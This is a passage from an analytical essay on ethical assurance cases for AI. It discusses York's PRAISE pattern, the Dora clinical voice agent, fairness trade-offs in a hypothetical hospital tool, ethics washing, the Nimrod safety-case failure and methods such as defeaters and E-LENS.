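- The developer and operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
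- Taxi drivers receive adequate compensation, such as retraining or redeployment.

This list, which Porter and colleagues offer only as a rough illustration, shows how the procedure can turn an objection into a condition. But the privacy guarantee covers only passengers, so a pedestrian filmed by the cars could reasonably reject the service as it stands. The list also includes nothing to help low-income residents with longer journeys.

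Powerful participants could also dominate the meeting. Rawls's remedy was a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose without knowing their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that a real taxi operator could reason this way. They prefer to hold everyone to the shared aim of an acceptable outcome, represent the most vulnerable groups well, and have an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused. Agreement at a meeting is still only evidence that nobody could reasonably reject the decision. Drivers who badly need money might accept a poor offer, and a company might refuse to agree for selfish reasons.

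### Why transparency supports the other modules

The argument works only if participants can see the evidence. Porter and colleagues distinguish *machine transparency*, which concerns what the system is doing, from *assurance transparency*, which concerns the decisions people made while building and checking it. A self-driving taxi provides machine transparency when it tells a remote operator that rain is degrading its sensors and that it will make an emergency stop unless a human takes over. If the taxis repeatedly fail to give way at certain junctions, investigators need assurance transparency to learn why the developers chose the training data.

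The pattern's standard for transparency comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Information should be sufficient but not excessive, truthful, relevant, and clear enough for its audience. Because transparency can also do harm, Porter and colleagues do not make it a core principle. A developer can hide a bad decision among too many documents, and publishing some details would make a system less secure.

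### Dora: the first real application

Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied PRAISE to Dora in *Ethics in conversation*. Dora is an AI voice agent that telephones patients for routine clinical conversations, and its best-studied use is checking on people after cataract surgery. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora by then, and hospitals were already using it routinely, so PRAISE was not being used to decide whether to launch a new product.

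There was good evidence that Dora worked. In one study, an ophthalmologist judged the same patients without knowing Dora's recommendations. Dora flagged 94 per cent of the patients the ophthalmologist thought needed attention (its sensitivity) and cleared 86 per cent of the others (its specificity). In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

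The six authors, three from York and three from Dora's developer, Ufonia, went further than a conventional evaluation might have by holding four workshops on the modules of PRAISE. Before discussing justice, they used the transparency module to identify assumptions behind their earlier claims, such as the idea that consistent calls lead to better health, and looked for evidence to support them.

The benefits to patients and hospitals were fairly well supported. Patients liked the convenience, and an economic analysis comparing 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones found savings of about £2,550. Even patients who couldn't use Dora might gain from the clinical time it freed. In one cataract service, the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks, and the target fell to three or four.

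The position of frontline clinicians was much less clear. Dora could free them for more skilled work, but it could also leave them with only the difficult cases and make burnout more likely. Trainees might lose the practice they get from routine calls. The team also found that risks to clinicians had received less attention than risks to patients, hospitals and the developer.

Clinicians also had little control. Hospitals decided to adopt Dora, and individual clinicians generally could not refuse. Once they had handed over a list of patients, they were less able to intervene, partly because Dora could make 80 calls at once, which made it useful but also meant that nobody could supervise them all in real time. It was also unclear whether a clinician would be liable for following a bad recommendation or for overruling a good one. Kaas and colleagues concluded that clinicians could become a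 moral crumple zone.

The team found no clear case of a problematic role combination, but this finding depends on the assumption that these limits on autonomy were not "undue". Clinicians in a public health service already follow many procedures they did not choose, so the limits Dora places on them may be normal for the job. The team left open whether normal limits are acceptable.

The justice workshop also identified patients whom Dora might put at a further disadvantage, including people whose first language is not English, people with complex needs and people uncomfortable on the telephone. The team suggested offering them a call from a person or a number to ring with concerns. For clinicians, it suggested that hospitals clarify who is responsible and provide chances for professional development. Kaas and colleagues report these as proposals, not as changes that Ufonia or a hospital had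 made.

Porter and colleagues named three early signs that PRAISE works: people can complete it, it reveals issues that other methods miss, and it leads to practical adjustments. Dora partly supports each. The workshops were feasible, although the case was unfinished, and the proposed adjustments were specific enough to act on. The evidence that PRAISE reveals hidden issues is weaker. Porter and Habli had already written about moral crumple zones in the PRAISE paper, and they co-wrote a separate paper on clinicians as "liability sinks" for AI. They would probably have looked for this problem without a diagram, and no one compared PRAISE with another method.

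Porter and colleagues had also left responsibility out of PRAISE because they considered it too legally complex, and they expected a separate argument to cover it. The Dora case suggests that the two arguments are hard to separate, because uncertainty about liability was one of the main reasons the distribution might be unfair to clinicians.

The most important unfinished work was a set of further workshops that Kaas and colleagues planned with patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers, technical staff and regulators. Without these groups, the developers and researchers had to estimate what others could reasonably reject. The team had also left out environmental damage and had no settled way to compare benefits to a patient's health with limits on a clinician's autonomy.

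### Joining ethics to safety

York later brought its ethics and safety work together. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an argument that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". It is balanced because it considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. It is integrated because it connects social, ethical and technical claims, and grounded because it keeps established safety practices, such as matching the effort to the risk. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025), where Habli and colleagues work, described the approach in its launch announcement as covering the whole system.

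Porter and colleagues regard safety as part of ethics, since avoiding harm is an ethical aim, and they suggest using AMLAS to support PRAISE's non-maleficence module. For the robo-taxi, an AMLAS case could support the claim that the vision system detects pedestrians reliably, which would help support a claim about the safety of the whole vehicle. The remaining risk to pedestrians would go into the residual risk matrix, and the justice module would then weigh that risk against what pedestrians gain.

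Connecting the arguments this way makes it harder to treat "acceptably safe" as a purely technical judgement, because the same accident rate may be acceptable for passengers who choose the service but unfair to pedestrians who get nothing from it. It also means that the team may have to revisit the ethical argument when new technical evidence appears. If testers found that the cars detected children less reliably than adults, the team would have to reconsider how risk is distributed as well as repair the model.

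In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) use the BIG argument as a basis to examine general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, such as clinical conversational assistants and systems that explain a self-driving car's decisions. They point out that established assurance methods are limited to specific contexts, and that the way developers build these models can exceed those limits. This is also a serious difficulty for PRAISE, because a team can't list everyone a system affects without knowing where and how people will use it.

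## Can a structured argument show that a system is ethical?

Even when a team knows exactly where and how people will use a system, those people can disagree about what would make it fair. Suppose, for example, that a hospital has a tool that flags patients who are likely to deteriorate, and tests it on 100 patients from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
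| Patients the tool flags | 50 | 15 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Deteriorating patients the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Stable patients the tool flags by mistake | 10 of 50 (20%) | 3 of 80 (under 4%) |

One team could argue that the tool is fair because its flags are right four times out of five in each group. Another could argue that it is unfair because it misses deteriorating patients twice as often in group B as in group A. Each team can state its definition of fairness as context, break its goal into claims that could be false, and cite the same test results. Neither would break a rule of GSN or TEA. A third team might conclude that group A is treated worse, because its stable patients are more than five times as likely to receive a false alarm.

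A better model would help, but it couldn't satisfy all three teams. Let $p$ be the share of a group that deteriorates, $s$ the share of those patients whom the tool flags, and $v$ the share of flags that are right. The share of stable patients whom the tool flags by mistake is then

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times s$$

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0375 for group B. If the groups deteriorate at different rates and the developers make $v$ and $s$ equal for both groups, $f$ must differ unless the tool never raises a false alarm.

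In practice the developers might struggle to equalise even $v$ and $s$. They could lower the threshold for flagging patients in group B so that the tool catches 16 of the 20. If that takes ten extra flags, only 16 of the 25 flags (64 per cent) are right, and nurses have a reason to take group B's flags less seriously.

Burr and Leslie rely on the warrant, not the diagram, to justify the choice of definition. In their example, the warrant was that a representative panel had chosen it. They also imagine software that would prompt a team to state which concept of fairness it is using. This reply is about half right. The case lets a reviewer see the choice and object to it, which a bare statement that "the tool is fair" does not. But a panel at another hospital could choose the other definition from the same figures, and its case would be just as well formed. "Fair" therefore means fair by the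 definition that this panel chose, so it matters whether anyone from group B was on the panel. An argument pattern that required every team to report all three error rates would at least make it harder to pick the flattering one.

### Harms that nobody can measure yet

Missed patients are easy to count, but PRAISE also covers harms that are much harder to measure, such as psychological harm, loss of privacy, economic exclusion and limits on autonomy. Porter and colleagues call the lack of defined measurement methods PRAISE's main practical limitation. They leave open how to measure these harms and how much of each is tolerable. They also expect that teams will often lack data on conditions before the system was introduced.

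A safety engineer can claim that a hazard has a probability below one in a million per year, but no one can yet say what the equivalent ethical claim would be for a taxi service that nudges residents into changing their habits. Safety engineers also stop reducing risk once it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and industry norms help them decide what is reasonable. Burr and Leslie say it isn't clear whether that approach will transfer to ethics.

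Porter and colleagues reply that a team can record its uncertainty in the three matrices and take it into account when the affected groups deliberate. This is sensible but limited. Courts award damages for pain without a unit of pain, but judges can compare each claim with earlier awards. Ethics assurance has hardly any completed cases to compare with. Teams may also give more attention to whatever has a number. In the Dora case, the team had a figure for the money saved but none for burnout among clinicians.

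The pattern also relies on participants to weigh ethical concerns against one another through deliberation. Porter and colleagues argue that these trade-offs depend on context and that standards probably can't settle them. They are probably right, but different participants might reach a different agreement on the same evidence.

NASA (2016) examined techniques for calculating how confident a reviewer should be in the conclusion of a safety argument, and found that they could give implausible results and needed more validation. Ethical arguments usually rest on less firm evidence than safety arguments do.

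### Are principles the wrong place to start?

Luke Munn, whom Porter and colleagues answer at some length, argues that AI ethics principles are meaningless because they leave contested words undefined and give no guidance for when principles conflict. He also argues that they are isolated, because engineers learn and work without them, and toothless, because nobody enforces them. He would prefer more "gruntwork", such as checking where a dataset came from and how good it is.

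York's reply to the charge of meaninglessness is fairly good. PRAISE divides "respect for autonomy" into separate claims about nudging, deception, consent and control, and it includes a place to argue about conflicts between principles. But the team must show that the system places no *undue* constraint on anyone, and Porter and colleagues say that what counts as undue "remains a question for debate". The argument still depends on a contested word, but now in a more specific claim. That is progress, because people can argue more usefully about whether a particular nudge is undue than about autonomy in general.

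Porter and colleagues respond to the objection about isolation by pointing out that Munn's gruntwork has a place in the pattern. A team would check its datasets under non-maleficence, perhaps using AMLAS. This seems their best answer, since it gives an engineer a specific task and explains why the task matters ethically.

The PRAISE paper says much less about enforcement. It predicts that companies will find ethics harder to ignore as ethical frameworks increasingly shape regulation and approval. That is a forecast about regulators, and nothing in PRAISE would bring it about. If a company finds that taxi drivers would bear risks and get no benefits, it should not deploy the system according to the pattern, but the pattern can't prevent it from doing so.

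Casuists raise a different objection. They think that each hard case is unique and that people should judge it by comparing it with clearer cases. A casuist might ask whether a robo-taxi filming pedestrians is more like a fixed security camera or a stranger following them with a phone. On this view, working through four principles can override a person's "proper feeling for the deeper demands of ethics", a phrase Porter and colleagues quote from the debate in medical ethics.

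They answer that comparing cases and applying principles can complement each other, and that a pattern is a starting point for judgement. The structure allows for both, since a team could use the comparison with security cameras to justify a claim about privacy, and participants in the final deliberation bring their intuitions as well as their principles. The casuist still has a point, because people filling in a template tend to look for what fits it. But the objection does little to weaken York's claim for its principles, which is modest. Porter and colleagues call them a "credible" and "promising" contribution, and say that they are neither sufficient for ethical AI nor the only way to achieve it.

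### Ethics washing and the burden on small teams

A company could publish an assurance case mainly to make a dubious project look respectable, a practice known as ethics washing. Burr and Leslie reply that an assurance case lays out its reasoning, so critics can find the weak step and may be able to use the law to hold the company to what it wrote. They add that having to connect actions to justifications throughout a project prevents superficiality. They also point out that people can misuse almost any tool, but admit that this answer is unsatisfying.

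That last claim is too strong, because a team can write the justifications afterwards. The rest of the answer depends on critics being able to read the case, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to give them access on the TEA platform. Even full publication may not be enough. Burr and Leslie use the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that trust requires ways to "actively check one another's claims", and O'Neill accepts that most people find such checking hard. Trade secrets and limited technical knowledge are obstacles. Burr and Leslie also worry that automated tools will produce large numbers of documents that even the developers haven't thought about.

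They suggest several remedies:

- independent auditors who can see sensitive evidence
- plain-language versions of a case for non-specialists
- contracts that make each organisation legally liable for the claims in its part of the case

The contracts look the most promising against ethics washing, because they would make false claims expensive. They would do less against claims that are true but carefully chosen, such as the claim that flags are right 80 per cent of the time.

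An honest team may instead find the work too much. Burr and Leslie accept that this concern is valid for small businesses and public bodies. They reply that ethical assurance should organise work that regulations already require, that a low-risk project can document its reflection without building a full case, and that patterns and certification schemes will make the job easier. Matching the effort to the risk is reasonable, although a team has to do some of the reflection before it knows that its project is low-risk. It doesn't help a small company building a high-risk medical tool. Dora's developer had help from three York researchers, and the case was still unfinished after four workshops.

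Burr and Leslie also consider the complaint that an ethical assurance case is always defeasible, meaning that it can be overturned. They call this "a feature (and not a bug)", because it would be an overstatement to claim certainty before anyone had used the technology. Leaving the argument open also gives affected people a reason to take part.

They are right that false certainty would be worse. But the tool is used on patients while the argument is still open to revision, so defeasibility helps them only if someone keeps looking for problems and has to act on any they find. A hospital could agree in advance to suspend the tool if it misses more than a set share of deteriorating patients in any group. The robo-taxi agreement contained a condition like this for air quality. Without such a condition, the case could remain open to revision for years without anything changing.

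### Do assurance cases work at all?

These replies assume that building an assurance case makes people think harder about a system. The best-known evidence to the contrary is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, over Afghanistan in September 2006. It caught fire, and everyone aboard was killed. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

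The Nimrod's safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, according to extracts from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. According to the passages in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and producing the case became a tick-box exercise.

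People on both sides of the debate cite this accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, so he blamed how people had done the work. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself invites this failure. Leveson argued in testimony after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (*Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, MIT Energy Initiative) that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and often ignore evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would instead design safety in from the beginning, because "it cannot be argued in after the fact".

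Leveson went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), stating that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson replied in *Review of "The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation"* that the paper gave no source for this and that published North Sea data didn't support it. Wilkinson had spent ten years regulating Britain's offshore industry and had helped develop its safety case regime, so he was not neutral, but his request for a source was fair. He also cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards, sometimes because a company was examining its operations systematically for the first time. The review also found mixed views on safety culture and doubts about whether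 the benefits justified the cost.

Wilkinson accepted the point about confirmation bias and proposed rigorous challenge by a well-qualified regulator as the remedy. Some engineers doubt that the problem is specific to safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list saw no systematic bias among assessors and noted that companies present the same case for the same equipment under other kinds of certification.

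Wilkinson's remedy is mostly unavailable for ethics. The offshore regulator can challenge an operator's safety case, but TEA and PRAISE have no regulator of their own that can reject a bad argument. Developers also have a stronger wish to believe the conclusion that an ethical case starts from, since few want to discover that their product is unfair. Leveson's objection therefore applies more strongly to ethical assurance than to the safety cases it was written about.

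York's own researchers concede that the evidence that safety cases help is poor. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found very little research on whether safety cases are a better use of money and effort than other safety work. Much of what exists consists of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects. The researchers accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, and they warn that the field could face "a crisis of legitimacy".

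*Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) gives two reasons for the shortage, both of which Burr and Leslie summarise. Safety cases are most common where accidents are severe but rare, so there are too few accidents to compare. Industries also develop safety cases so differently that researchers can't easily tell which part makes a difference.

Burr and Leslie expect similar difficulties with ethical assurance. They seem right to be cautious about the variety of methods, but rarity should be less of a problem for many ethical harms. In the invented hospital, the tool misses 8 of every 20 deteriorating patients in group B, so a researcher wouldn't have to wait decades to observe harm. Some hospitals could build a TEA case while others commissioned an ordinary statistical audit, and the researcher could compare the gap in missed cases a year later.

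Habli and his co-authors outline a study of this kind for aircraft software. It would compare a structured safety case with a hazard log and with the usual certification documents, first on how well engineers understand the hazards and then on safety events over five years. They expect a clearer argument to help with novel software, such as a system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot, and to make little difference for conventional brakes. They admit the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it.

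There is some direct evidence from healthcare. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied clinical teams at several sites and found that they struggled to use safety cases as intended, to show that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. The teams often found problems that frontline staff had no power to fix. Some used the safety case to get senior leaders' attention and ask for resources, though some of the problems were beyond the leaders' control too. This was useful, but it didn't show that a service was safe. Clinicians might use an ethical case in the same way, to show managers that they carry the blame for a tool they can't control.

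### Writing down the reasons for doubt

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free from confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Several researchers have concluded that whoever writes a safety case should also have to argue against it.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds this into York's usual method. After adding each level of claims, the person writing the case looks for challenges before going further. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false. An *undercutting* challenge is a reason to doubt the link between a claim and its support, and the claim may still be true. Suppose a team claims that the hospital tool misses equally few patients in each group. The 40 per cent figure for group B would rebut the claim. If the hospital had failed to record some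 patients' deterioration, that would undercut it, because the true rates could be better or worse than those measured in the test.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made such doubts central to Assurance 2.0, a method they proposed in 2020. Authors record each reason for doubt as a *defeater* in the case, investigate it, and either answer it with further argument and evidence or change the claim. The answered defeaters stay on record, so a reviewer can see what the authors considered instead of starting from scratch. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

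Recording doubts about the argument is a good answer to the Nimrod problem, because it is harder to keep assuming that an aircraft is "safe anyway" while writing down how it might catch fire. It only partly remedies confirmation bias, since teams can choose doubts they know how to answer. TEA's data model also has defeaters, so a team could adopt the practice now.

Bloomfield and Rushby's stopping point is much harder to reach in ethics. A test can settle whether the hospital recorded every deterioration, but not whether the team should have compared missed patients instead of correct flags. Reasonable people may still object to the team's choice after they have seen all the evidence. A team that argues an ethical case honestly would probably keep some defeaters permanently open, and record who holds them and why it went ahead.

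### Starting from what people could lose

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) start from what stakeholders would find unacceptable to lose, rather than from the claim that a system is ethical. They adapt System Theoretic Process Analysis, a way of finding hazards that grew out of Leveson's work on accidents.

In Zhou and Chen's example, the loss is a system's ability to explain its decisions in a way users can understand. One hazard that could lead to this loss is a wrong explanation. Its possible causes include an unsuitable explanation method, wrong settings, poor data and missing documentation. Zhou and Chen turn these causes into constraints, then into requirements, and give a method for checking each requirement. One requirement is that the system should display how faithfully an explanation reflects what the model did. The assurance case argues that the developers have met the requirements,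 and ethics experts or regulators check the evidence.

This order makes a team think about failure before it has a conclusion to defend, and it gives engineers more precise instructions than a principle would. But the finished case still includes the claim that "all ethical hazards are mitigated", which is true only if the list of losses was complete. The software also presents the requirements as a checklist, although Porter and colleagues warn against treating an ethical argument as one. A developer could tick the box for displaying the faithfulness score even if the score were poor, although a separate constraint requires a new explanation when users are dissatisfied.

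E-LENS takes its requirements from users, whom Zhou and Chen define as the people who rely on a system to inform their decisions. They apply the method to a tool that shortlists job applicants, so the user is the recruiter. Applicants seem to fit only one of their seven stakeholder groups, "visitors/general public", which Zhou and Chen leave out when they map what each stakeholder wants. A recruiter who wanted a reliable shortlist might be happy with a tool whose choices were right 80 per cent of the time for both group A and group B. A well-qualified applicant from group B, twice as likely to be passed over as one from group A, would have good reason to object, but the analysis has no step in which applicants can raise objections.
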